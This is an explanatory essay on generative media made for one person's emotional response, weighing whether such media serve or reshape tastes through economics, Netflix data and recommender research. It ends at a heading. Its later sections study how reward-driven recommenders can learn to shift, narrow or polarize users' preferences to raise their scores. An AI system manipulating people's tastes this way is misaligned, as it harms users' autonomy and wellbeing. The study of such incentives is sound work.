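# Generative media optimized for individual emotional response and the shaping of preferences

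## What it means to make media for one person's emotional response

Generative media optimized for individual emotional response are songs, images, videos or texts that a model makes for one person or a narrow group and adjusts according to how they react. Recommenders, which pick items for a user from an existing catalogue, already fill the feeds and queues of most large platforms, and generative models can now produce the items themselves. Combining the two raises the questions of whether such media would satisfy or change people's existing tastes, meaning their lasting dispositions to enjoy and choose some kinds of media over others, and whether a change would be bad.

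Ines, a hypothetical listener, subscribes to a music-streaming service, says she loves folk music, and listens mostly in the evening after work. The service now fills her queue with recordings that other people made for other audiences. It could start making songs for her alone, measuring her response to each one and using that response to make the next. Engineers call this a closed loop.

### From choosing songs to making them

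A conventional recommender chooses from items that already exist. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu et al., 2025) describes the standard method. For a user *u* and every item *i* in a set of candidates, the system computes a score *f(u, i)* that estimates how well the two match, then ranks the items by score and shows the top few. Even with perfect scoring, it can't recommend anything better than the best item in the set. If Ines would love a slow ballad for voice and hurdy-gurdy and nobody has recorded one, the service can only offer her the closest match it has.

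Generation removes that limit. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for building a video generator at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The term "generative recommendation" can mislead, because it also covers models that generate an identifier and then look up an existing item. Generation also lets a service respond to a reaction by changing the item itself. When Ines skips a catalogue song, a recommender can try a different recording, while a generator can keep the melody, slow the tempo, change the voice and test whether she keeps listening.

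Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest may have hoped the bowl would go away. They write that the comparison strains once the host can "bioengineer chips with incredible precision to maximize your consumption". They were describing platforms that choose from an enormous stock of content, but the description fits a music generator more literally because it makes the content itself.

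Commercial music services have gone only part of the way. Spotify's catalogue already contains AI-generated artists, and the company plans to mark them with "AI persona" badges, according to Euronews in *Spotify moves to expose the AI-generated artists flooding its platform* (2026). Those tracks would reach Ines by selection, like any other recording, and nobody made them with her in mind. A remix service would come closer. Spotify aims to launch one in 2027, according to *Spotify Targets 2027 Launch For AI Remix Service* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *A Spotify új appja saját ízlésed szerint generálja neked a zenei mixedet*, gives the example of turning a folk song into a dance track, for a possible extra fee of four to five dollars a month. But a listener has to ask for a remix, while the service in the closed loop infers what to make from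 Ines's reactions without her asking.

### From what Ines values to what the system raises

A service cannot directly observe what Ines values in music over months or years, so it relies on a chain of proxies. It uses the feeling a song gives her as a proxy for the song's value to her, and some measurement as a proxy for that feeling. Engineers then turn the measurement, or something easier to collect, into a number and train the system to increase it. Each of these substitutions can fail even if the others hold.

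Moving from what a person values to what they feel is partly a philosophical step. A song may move Ines to tears because it played at her father's funeral, but she may not want to hear it on an ordinary day. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) defends the measurement of pleasure against sceptical economists, but even it applies its theory only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that pleasure is a relevant standard.

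Researchers can measure affective response, the feeling itself, through ratings, bodily signs and brain activity. Kahneman and colleagues concede that these measures correlate imperfectly, and timing also matters. In one experiment they recount, viewers moved a sliding knob to report their pleasure or discomfort during sixteen short film clips and rated each clip afterwards. For the pleasant clips, the later rating had a correlation of 0.77 with the average of the strongest moment and the final one. Once the researchers controlled for that average, a clip's length made almost no difference. If music works the same way, Ines's rating after a song would reflect its climax and ending far more than the minutes in between.

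In practice, few commercial systems get as far as emotion. Most large platforms rank primarily by predicted engagement, that is, by a forecast of recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) document in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They sort the metrics in use into six classes:

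- retention (whether users come back)
- engagement
- quality scores for items
- surveys about single items
- surveys about the platform as a whole
- user controls such as "see less like this"

None of the six directly measures emotion. Item surveys probably come closest, and five of the seven platforms used them. But platforms show these surveys to only a small fraction of users and must predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

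Cunningham and colleagues point out that a ranking formula weighs the actions users are predicted to take on each item, that a team usually decides whether to launch a feature after an experiment of one or two weeks, and that a company pursues goals such as daily users or revenue. These objectives have different horizons, the lengths of time over which a system counts the results of its choices. A two-week experiment would barely detect a change in taste that happens over a year.

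A metric can serve both the user and the firm, which makes it hard to tell why the firm chose it. Around 2012 YouTube changed its main target from clicks to watch time. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) find that the literature explains the change both by clicks rewarding misleading thumbnails and by watch time converting more directly into advertising. Both explanations may be true, and Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures the value of recommendations by the engagement they add. It says higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but its model describes choice and does not estimate welfare.

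Engagement is a noisy measure even of an item's quality. Guo, Lee and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, warn that views and clicks at Netflix reflect the model's behaviour, the way the interface presents the item and the size of its audience, as well as the quality of the content. Ines may play a song to the end because it came first in the queue and her hands were too wet to skip it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suspects that systems that learn from behaviour are also biased, giving quick emotional reactions more weight than considered judgments because those reactions are frequent and easy to predict. The argument is theoretical but plausible.

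A service that trained its model on Ines's emotional response would therefore have better evidence of what she feels, but not of whether she values feeling it.

### Four meanings of "preference"

Platforms often justify personalization by saying it gives people what they prefer. "Prefer" can mean choose, enjoy, crave or endorse, and for Ines these may be four different kinds of music.

Her log shows that she chooses breakup ballads on most nights, whatever she tells her friends about folk. The psychologist Tom Stafford describes a similar split in his own listening in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*. He notes that economists tend to trust what people choose, which they call revealed preference, over what people say they like, or stated preference. The two partly overlap. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalized news service, users' most-clicked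 category was among their stated preferences about 77% of the time, but those preferences didn't reflect much of the wider variation in their clicks.

Enjoyment is also distinct from choice. Kahneman and colleagues separate "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a choice, from "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters even though his experiences with them are very different. Ordinary listeners remember their experiences better than he does, but Ines could still keep choosing a playlist that gives her little pleasure.

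Craving, a felt pull towards something, can grow without any growth in enjoyment, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue for addictive drugs in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Behavioural data do not easily separate an urge from a wish. Kleinberg and colleagues show why with a model of a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If the current item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides. Sessions may then lengthen because the reflective side wants more of the content or because the content triggers the impulse more often, and one cannot tell which from session length alone. Where impulse explains the extra time, engagement can rise while the user gets less out of the visit. This conclusion assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues state, that the reflective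 side's preferences are the person's actual ones.

A person endorses a preference when, on reflection, she is content to have it and act on it. Ines, for example, may endorse her love of folk but merely put up with the ballads. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, form desires about which of their desires should move them to act. His best-known case, summarized in course notes from Pomona College, is the unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a milder case from media, the guilty pleasure, which is a film that someone enjoys while wishing that they did not. It also describes the reverse case, in which one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them.

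Because the word is ambiguous, evidence about one of its senses does not settle the others. For example, in *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI) summarizes an article arguing that an observer cannot tell from people's choices what they want or what is best for them. Khosrowi and Beck go further in *Like It or Not* (2026), arguing that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. They dispute the usual defence that recommenders do good by satisfying preferences.

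### Serving a taste, reshaping it, and changing the menu

We need definitions that an experiment could check to ask whether generated media would serve Ines's taste or reshape it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model that represents a user's taste at time *t* as a list of weights, *u<sub>t</sub>*, and an item as a list of features, *x*. The item's value to the user is the sum of each weight times its matching feature, *u<sub>t</sub> · x*. At each step the system offers a menu, the user chooses from it, and the user's taste may then change.

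Suppose Ines starts with a weight of 3 on folk and 1 on dance, so a pure folk song is worth 3 to her. After a year of dance remixes, her weights are 1 on folk and 4 on dance, and a pure dance track is worth 4. The service's score has risen from 3 to 4, but by her original taste, the value of her music has fallen from 3 to 1. Ordinary engagement metrics don't measure this difference. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

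Generated media *serve* a person's taste to the extent that they suit it better than the catalogue would, judged by the taste she would have had without them. They *reshape* her taste to the extent that she would choose or enjoy different items from the same set than she would have without them, and the difference lasts. Reshaping is a preference shift with a known cause, and it may be good or bad. The same system could serve Ines well in January and reshape her taste by June.

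Both definitions depend on a comparison with life without the generator, because tastes drift anyway. Carroll and colleagues propose two baselines: the user's initial taste, which they call very crude, and the "natural" drift of a user who receives random recommendations. But random recommendations can also influence taste, so a randomized trial would be more convincing. Researchers could assign listeners with similar starting tastes to either the generator or the ordinary catalogue for six months, then have everyone choose among and rate the same unfamiliar songs, and repeat the test some weeks after the generator stops. A lasting gap between the groups would be evidence of reshaping. To test for serving, they could play Ines's generated songs to catalogue listeners who began with tastes like hers. If those listeners also prefer the songs to their usual music, the songs suit the original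 taste. If only Ines does, the songs may suit a taste that the generator helped to form, although the difference could also reflect an imperfect match between her and the other listeners.

The identical set of songs is essential because behaviour can change when only the options on offer have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by boosting videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Among users randomly assigned to the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that the campaign revealed an existing demand, which the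 recommender then updated its feeds to match. On this reading, the viewers' tastes did not change. But the logs record only behaviour, so it is hard to rule out that some viewers also grew fonder of celebrities. Ashton and Franklin note that when a system keeps learning, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

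### Four views and the facts that divide them

One view holds that generated media would mainly serve existing tastes, because a model that can make anything can satisfy interests that no catalogue covers. Critics reply that a system rewarded for strong responses would shift people's tastes in ways that make them easier to please, since that would increase its reward. Others worry that tastes would stagnate even without such steering, because music that always satisfies immediately would deprive listeners of the unfamiliar and difficult encounters through which tastes develop. A fourth view holds that a change of taste is not bad in itself and should be judged by whether the person who ends up with the new taste endorses it on reflection.

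Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for serving is strong only if models can fit media closely to one person's feelings, and if a strong emotional response is a fair sign of what that person enjoys or endorses, rather than craves. The fear of steering depends on whether exposure can change tastes meaningfully, and on whether recommenders, after years with very large audiences, have changed their users' tastes or only what those users are shown. The worry about stagnation depends on how liking develops with repetition, and on whether people tire of a perfect fit and look for something else. Answers to these questions would not refute the endorsement view, but that view has its own empirical problem, because a system that can change what Ines likes might also change what she is content to like.

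## The case that generated media would serve people's tastes

Companies that build generative feeds present them mainly as a way to give people more choice. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI would add "a whole new category of content" to Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune (2024). Webull reported that on the company's second-quarter call in 2026 he spoke of a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" alongside posts from friends and creators. Optimists about generated media reason that a fixed catalogue misses unusual tastes, that a generator can serve them, and that people can stop watching if it serves them badly.

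Cheng and colleagues expect the gaps to be especially wide in short video, where interests are varied and change quickly. When Kuaishou tested their generator on advertising, ad revenue was up to 1.87% higher than with a strong recommender that chose among existing videos. Better-fitting ads could explain the rise, but revenue measures the benefit to the company, and viewers may have gained little.

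### What extra variety is worth

Books offer some market evidence on what consumers gain. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) sampled more than 330,000 of the roughly ten million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases nearly tripled after 2022, and by 2025 a detector found AI text in more than half of new titles. Readers used the average AI book much less than the average human-written one, but Reimers and Waldfogel still estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. In a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they call the gain only modest.

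A flood of books can help readers even if most are poor, because readers can ignore the poor ones. In the simplest version of the model, surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σ*e*<sup>δ</sup>), where δ is a book's appeal and the sum runs over all available books. An appealing book adds much more to the sum than an unappealing one, which adds almost nothing.

The gain is larger when nobody can predict which products people will love. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel studied recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. The usual "long tail" calculation assumes the added products have little appeal. But if appeal is unpredictable at release, some of them turn out to be favourites, and the benefit may be more than ten times as large.

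This reasoning could extend to media made for one person. Suppose a generator predicts Ines's taste so poorly that each song it makes has only a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a favourite. After 100 songs, the chance of at least one favourite is still about 87%. But most readers never have to read a book that nobody likes, whereas Ines would have to hear many of the failed songs herself unless the service could screen them without her.

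### Stable tastes and consumption capital

A wider choice of media serves Ines only if she has tastes for it to match. The best-known argument that people have settled tastes comes from the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look to changes in prices and incomes to explain changes in behaviour.

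Their argument depends on what people have tastes *for*. In their account, households do not want market goods as such. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they do want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. One such commodity is music appreciation, *M*:

*M = M(t, S)*

Here *t* is time spent on music and *S* is the listener's music capital, a form of consumption capital that grows with past appreciation and with education. The listener's utility, *U(M, Z)*, depends on appreciation and on everything else she consumes, *Z*. This function stays fixed as the cost of producing appreciation changes. If Ines at first needs two hours of dance music to get the appreciation she later gets from thirty minutes, its price in time has fallen by three quarters. She consumes more of it for the same reason she would buy more of anything that became cheaper.

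The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it, and he described this as a change in the listener. Stigler and Becker thought that description explained nothing. They called music a "beneficial" addiction because past consumption builds capital, and heroin a "harmful" one because past consumption depletes it. A heroin user gets less euphoria from each dose and may take more to compensate, so use can rise while euphoria falls.

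John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertisers create wants. Stigler and Becker replied that an advertisement changes how much consumers believe a product will deliver, rather than their tastes, and they allowed that the belief may be false. Stable tastes therefore don't guarantee that a seller will satisfy them.

Stable tastes in this sense are also compatible with reshaping as the previous section defined it. Stigler and Becker could accept that after a year with the generator, Ines would pick dance tracks over folk from an identical set of songs. They would say that she had accumulated dance capital while her utility function stayed the same. Because the same function applies in January and December, the optimist can use it as a fixed standard for judging whether she is better off.

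Some cultural economists explain the pattern differently. *Demand*, a chapter in a handbook of cultural economics, discusses both consumption capital and "learning by consuming", in which people discover through experience how much they like something. On that account, the remixes may have helped Ines discover a taste she already had. This is probably the most favourable reading for the optimist, because a generator that offers many kinds of music would help people find out what they like.

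### How past listening changes later listening

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned consumption capital into a full model of habits. They apply it to cigarettes and cocaine, but also to music, television, jogging and religion. A person's utility at time *t* is

*u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]*

where *c* is consumption of the habit-forming good, *y* is consumption of everything else and *S* is the stock of consumption capital. Leaving aside a term for deliberate spending to change the stock, it evolves as

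*dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t)*

Consumption adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock fades each period. The person chooses *c* to maximize her lifetime utility, accounting for how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's stock.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. A larger stock must make additional consumption more attractive, but this is not enough, because a person who looks ahead also weighs the effects on her future. In their version with quadratic utility, the condition is

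*(σ + 2δ)α<sub>cS</sub> > −α<sub>SS</sub>*

where σ measures how heavily she discounts the future, α<sub>cS</sub> measures how much the stock raises the value of consuming a little more, and −α<sub>SS</sub> measures how quickly further additions to the stock become less useful or more damaging. People who discount the future heavily are thus more prone to addiction.

A simplified weekly example shows the mechanism. Suppose half of Ines's stock of dance listening fades each week and each hour she listens adds 1. She ignores the future entirely, an extreme case that the model allows. After subtracting the value of her time, her benefit from *c* hours in a week is

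*(1 + 0.25S)c − c²/2*

Her benefit in a given week is highest if she listens for 1 + 0.25*S* hours. With no stock, she listens for 1 hour. The next week her stock is 1 and she listens for 1.25 hours, and the week after that for 1.44. Her listening approaches 2 hours a week, her stock approaches 4, and her weekly benefit rises from 0.5 towards 2.

Now suppose that each unit of the stock also does her 0.75 of harm a week, perhaps by spoiling her enjoyment of other music. This harm comes from past listening, so it doesn't change the number of hours that suits her best this week, and her listening follows exactly the same path as before.

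| Week | Hours | Benefit if the stock does no harm | Benefit if the stock is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of listening | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Settled habit | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| First week after stopping | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Third week after stopping | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

If the stock is harmful, the settled habit leaves the listener with a benefit below the 0 she would have had if she had never started. Stopping would make the next week even worse, so a listener who ignores the future continues. One who looked ahead would see that stopping gives a higher total benefit than continuing within six weeks.

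Small differences can also have lasting effects. If each unit of stock added more than half an hour to her listening, she would build up stock faster than it faded, and her hours would keep rising. Becker and Murphy show that when habits are strong, a temporary event such as peer pressure in adolescence or the stress of war can push someone past a threshold, after which high consumption sustains itself. The utility function stays the same in both cases.

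### What Netflix gains from personalization

Netflix provides a detailed estimate of what fitting media to individuals adds, although it fits them by selection and not by generation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (first released in 2025) uses the viewing of about two million US subscribers over 35 days in early 2025, when some 7,000 titles were available. On each day, the model has a subscriber either choose one title or watch nothing on Netflix. The value of title *j* to user *i* on day *t* is

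*A<sub>it</sub> · B<sub>j</sub> + recommendation bonus + random variation*

*B<sub>j</sub>* is a list of characteristics that the model learns for the title, and *A<sub>it</sub>* is the set of weights the user gives them, which the model infers from what she has already watched. The bonus applies if the title appears among her recommendations, and its size depends on the title and its place on the homepage. The higher a title's value, the more likely she is to choose it.

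Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so the effect of a recommendation is hard to separate from taste. To isolate it, the researchers used the variation in recommendations left after accounting for what the recommender knew about each user. Some of that variation comes from deliberate random exploration. They then checked their model with a five-week experiment that had eight arms of about one million users each. In each arm, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from a random selection of other titles. The researchers measured whether viewing moved to other titles or away from Netflix when titles became less prominent. The model's predictions correlated with the measured shifts at 0.86.

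After checking the model in this way, they simulated simpler recommenders. Engagement, here the probability that a subscriber plays anything on a given day, would fall by 4% under matrix factorization, an older method of inferring tastes from patterns in who watched what. It would fall by 12% if everyone saw the same popular titles and by 16% if recommendations were random. Matrix factorization and the popularity-based recommender would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles. Because these losses are simulated, they depend on the model in a way that results from a direct trial of the older systems would not.

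People to whom Netflix recommends a title watch it much more often than an average user who does not see it recommended. By one calculation, about 51% of this difference arises because they were already more likely to watch it, and 42% because they respond more strongly than average to the recommendation. Only about 7% comes from the effect that displaying the title would have on an average user. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from matching titles to viewers, which gives some support to the optimistic view.

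But showing people what they will watch does not necessarily serve a taste they already had. The weights *A<sub>it</sub>* change as a subscriber watches more, and the researchers did not try to determine whether her viewing history reveals her taste or forms it. It is also unclear how far the results extend to generated media. Moderately popular titles gained most from targeting, while the least popular may be too niche to target well. A generator might serve those niche tastes, but a service that cannot identify who wants an obscure film may also be unable to determine what to make for that person.

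### When extra viewing counts as a benefit

Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee, so watching another film takes only their time. If a subscriber chooses it over everything else she could do that evening, the optimist infers that it is worth more to her than the alternatives. By this reasoning, the 4% to 16% of viewing that personalization adds benefits viewers as well as Netflix, but the inference holds only if people's choices reflect what makes them better off.

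Economists call films and songs experience goods because people learn their value by consuming them. A recommendation can help a viewer find a film she will enjoy, but it can also raise her expectations of one she won't. The Netflix model counts a play in both cases, which is one reason it doesn't estimate welfare. People can also choose on impulse what they would reject on reflection, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A later section covers evidence of unwanted use.

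Habits create another problem, which better information about each film would not solve. In the example above, Ines's hours double whether her stock of past listening helps or harms her. A service with only her log could not determine whether her weekly benefit had risen to 2 or fallen to −1.

An alternative to counting plays is to ask people how much money they would accept to give something up, which has the advantage of getting their considered judgment. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports two surveys of US adults that did this for generative AI as a whole. The average amount rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40, so a minority of users seem to account for much of the total. But this method would not solve the problem of habits. Once her listening has settled, Ines would want 2 units of compensation to skip a week whether the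 habit was good for her (2 if she listens, 0 if she skips) or bad (−1 if she listens, −3 if she skips). Telling the two apart would require comparing her with someone who never started.

### The charge that stable tastes explain everything

Gene Callahan objected in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker had defined changes of taste out of existence. On their account, if Ines moves from folk to dance, she has built up dance capital, and if she moves back, that capital has faded. Nobody observes the capital directly, so an economist can always choose a history of it that fits. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, had already distinguished personal capital, from a person's own past, from social capital, which comes from the influence of others. This distinction makes the theory more realistic, but it also gives the economist more room to fit whatever people do.

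Stigler and Becker anticipated part of this. They called their hypothesis "trivial" in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible. They accepted that it could not be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by whether it yields more useful predictions than its rivals.

Becker and Murphy's model gives the best reply because its predictions can be tested. It implies that a smoker who knows cigarettes will cost more next year will smoke less now, since smoking now would leave her with a stronger and more expensive habit. A smoker who ignores the future would not respond until the price rose. The model also implies that a lasting price rise reduces consumption more in the long run than at first. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) used data on adults from a US health survey to compare the model with two rival models,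 one in which smoking is not addictive and one in which smokers are short-sighted. The estimates supported the assumption that smoking is addictive.

This reply defends the model of habits more than the claim about tastes. A price test can show that people look ahead, but someone whose tastes changed with experience, and who expected them to, could behave the same way. The test is also hard to apply to streaming. As the Netflix researchers point out, subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so there are no price differences to measure demand with. A service could instead announce that it will withdraw its generator in six months and see whether listeners cut back beforehand. Until someone runs such a test, the theory's record with cigarettes is only weak support for applying it to generated songs.

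### How free people are to stop

The optimist's other safeguard is that users can leave. If Ines dislikes what the generator makes, she can close the app, so a service that wants to keep her must do better. This works well against songs she dislikes straight away. It is weaker where habits form, because she is choosing whether to listen tonight, after past listening has already changed how both options would feel. In the harmful version of the example, she stays because leaving would take her from −1 to −3.

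Becker and Murphy answer that people can stop even when stopping is very hard. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot, and argue that both act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits large enough to justify the short-term difficulties. They also explain that strong addictions end abruptly because, when present and future consumption reinforce each other strongly, cutting back a little is not a stable plan. Many people do quit. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that US cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which they take as strong evidence that most smokers were not short-sighted.

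Designers can also make it easier to break a bad habit without leaving the service. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a feed of generated videos that users could steer by saying what they were in the mood for. OpenAI also planned to ask users periodically about their wellbeing and offer to adjust their feeds, and said it was not optimizing for time spent. Such controls would let Ines ask for folk again without giving up the generator. But Sora has been unavailable since April 2026, so its feed offers little evidence about whether people use these controls once they have formed a habit.

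The smoking example only partly supports the argument from exit. Smokers had an official report that described a specific danger, and smoking still took years to decline. Ines has no comparable information about what a year of generated dance music would do to her enjoyment of folk, and she may not notice a gradual loss. The consumer in Becker and Murphy's model also takes goods and prices as given. No seller in the model observes her stock of past consumption and designs the next item to build on it, as a closed loop could.

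## The case that the system would steer people's tastes

Critics of the optimistic view argue that a media service that learns from a person's reactions could change her tastes, because doing so would raise its score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a strong version of this claim in his book *Human Compatible*, writing that the solution for an algorithm rewarded for clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The forum writer zdgroff (2021) found this surprising and asked for evidence in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Theory and simulation support the claim that such an incentive exists, but the evidence that deployed systems act on it is weaker.

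### How a system can change its users without anyone intending it

A system that learns by trial and error offers items, records the plays, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score. Suppose some run of songs leaves Ines easier to please. Her plays go up afterwards, so the system repeats the run with her and with listeners like her. Nobody at the company has to intend this, and the software needs no explicit representation of her taste. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem. A recommender graded on predicting clicks can raise its grade either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

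A system can score higher by serving some tastes than by serving others. Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out that a catalogue may hold more content for some tastes, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. Gaps in a catalogue matter less for a generator, which can make the missing content. But a generator that makes better dance music than folk would still score higher if Ines came to prefer dance.

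In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) explain how a recommendation can affect a recommender's later reward by changing the user's interests. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of the two, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Later clicks therefore depend on interests that the recommender doesn't observe, and its recommendations can change those interests.

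In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a standard algorithm called Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations. It then collected clicks more reliably by matching the views it had induced. The simulation was small, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built opinion shift into their users, so it shows only that an ordinary algorithm will exploit such a shift when it can.

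### A decision model in which the user's taste can change

Engineers usually describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state *s* and takes an action *a*. A transition function *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function *R*, which never changes, scores the result. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over a horizon of *H* steps.

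Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

*M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩*

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions, as before. Each *θ* in the set *Θ* is a possible cognitive state of the person, covering whatever affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R<sub>θ</sub>*. The transition function becomes

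*T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)*

so an action can alter both the outside situation and the reward function by which the person will judge what comes next. For Ines, *s* might be the record of what she has heard, *θ* her current taste and *a* the next song.

Once the reward function can change, "maximize reward" is ambiguous. One standard scores each item by the taste the person has when she meets it:

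*U<sub>real-time</sub> = Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)*

Another scores every item by the taste she started with:

*U<sub>initial</sub> = Σ R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)*

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, implicitly maximize the real-time version, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

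Carroll, Foote and colleagues also use the model to define an "influence incentive". A policy influences the person if her reward function evolves differently under that policy than under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes the objective influences her.

### When steering pays

A hypothetical viewer with broad tastes plays 60% of the varied items a system offers but only 50% of items from one narrow genre. After five items in a row from that genre, her taste narrows, and from then on she plays 90% of the genre's items.

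Over 5 items, the varied feed gets 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 plays and the narrow feed gets 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so steering produces fewer plays. Over 20 items, the varied feed gets 12 plays. The narrow feed gets 2.5 from the first five items and 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 from the rest, for a total of 16.

| Items counted | Varied feed | Narrow feed, by her taste at each moment | Narrow feed, by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
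| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 10 |

Given the same instruction to maximize plays, a system that counts 5 items leaves her taste alone and one that counts 20 changes it. Steering slightly reduces plays at first and increases them by more later, so it raises the total only if the system counts enough items to include the later gain. The gain overtakes the loss at the seventh item. Some systems have no fixed endpoint and instead give each play a little less weight than the one before. For these systems, steering increases the weighted total if each play counts for more than about 76% of the previous one.

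The last column shows that the better feed depends on which of her tastes is used to judge it. The narrow feed beats the varied one by 16 to 12 when each item is judged by her taste at that moment. The varied feed wins by 12 to 10 when everything is judged by her original taste, because the 20 narrow items are then worth 10. More data would not remove this disagreement, because both comparisons are correct. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every taste the person could come to have.

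Using a person's original taste as the standard also has problems. In one of their examples, a system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system should keep him that way under this standard, and pull him back if he later changes his mind. They compare eight possible standards and find fault with each. A later section returns to this problem.

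Their main theorem generalizes the viewer example to any person with two possible tastes who can move from the first to the second but not back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, then for a long enough horizon the real-time standard always creates an incentive to cause the move. In the example, 0.9 is greater than 0.6, so a long enough horizon will make up for any finite initial loss. The assumption that she cannot move back matters, because if the viewer recovered her broad tastes whenever she watched something else, the system would have to keep accepting losses to narrow them.

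A shorter horizon is not a complete remedy either. Only a short-sighted system has reason to use clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Good generated media might also weaken the incentive to steer. If a generator could make varied items that the viewer played 90% of the time, narrowing her taste would gain nothing, and the system would never recover the initial loss. The optimist's best case, in which a generator can satisfy people as they are, is therefore also one in which the system has less incentive to change them. But this depends on what the system maximizes. The share of items played can't exceed 100%, whereas a service that maximized the strength of emotional response would gain from shifting Ines's taste towards whatever moved her most, even if she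 already liked everything it made.

### Estimating and penalizing the shift

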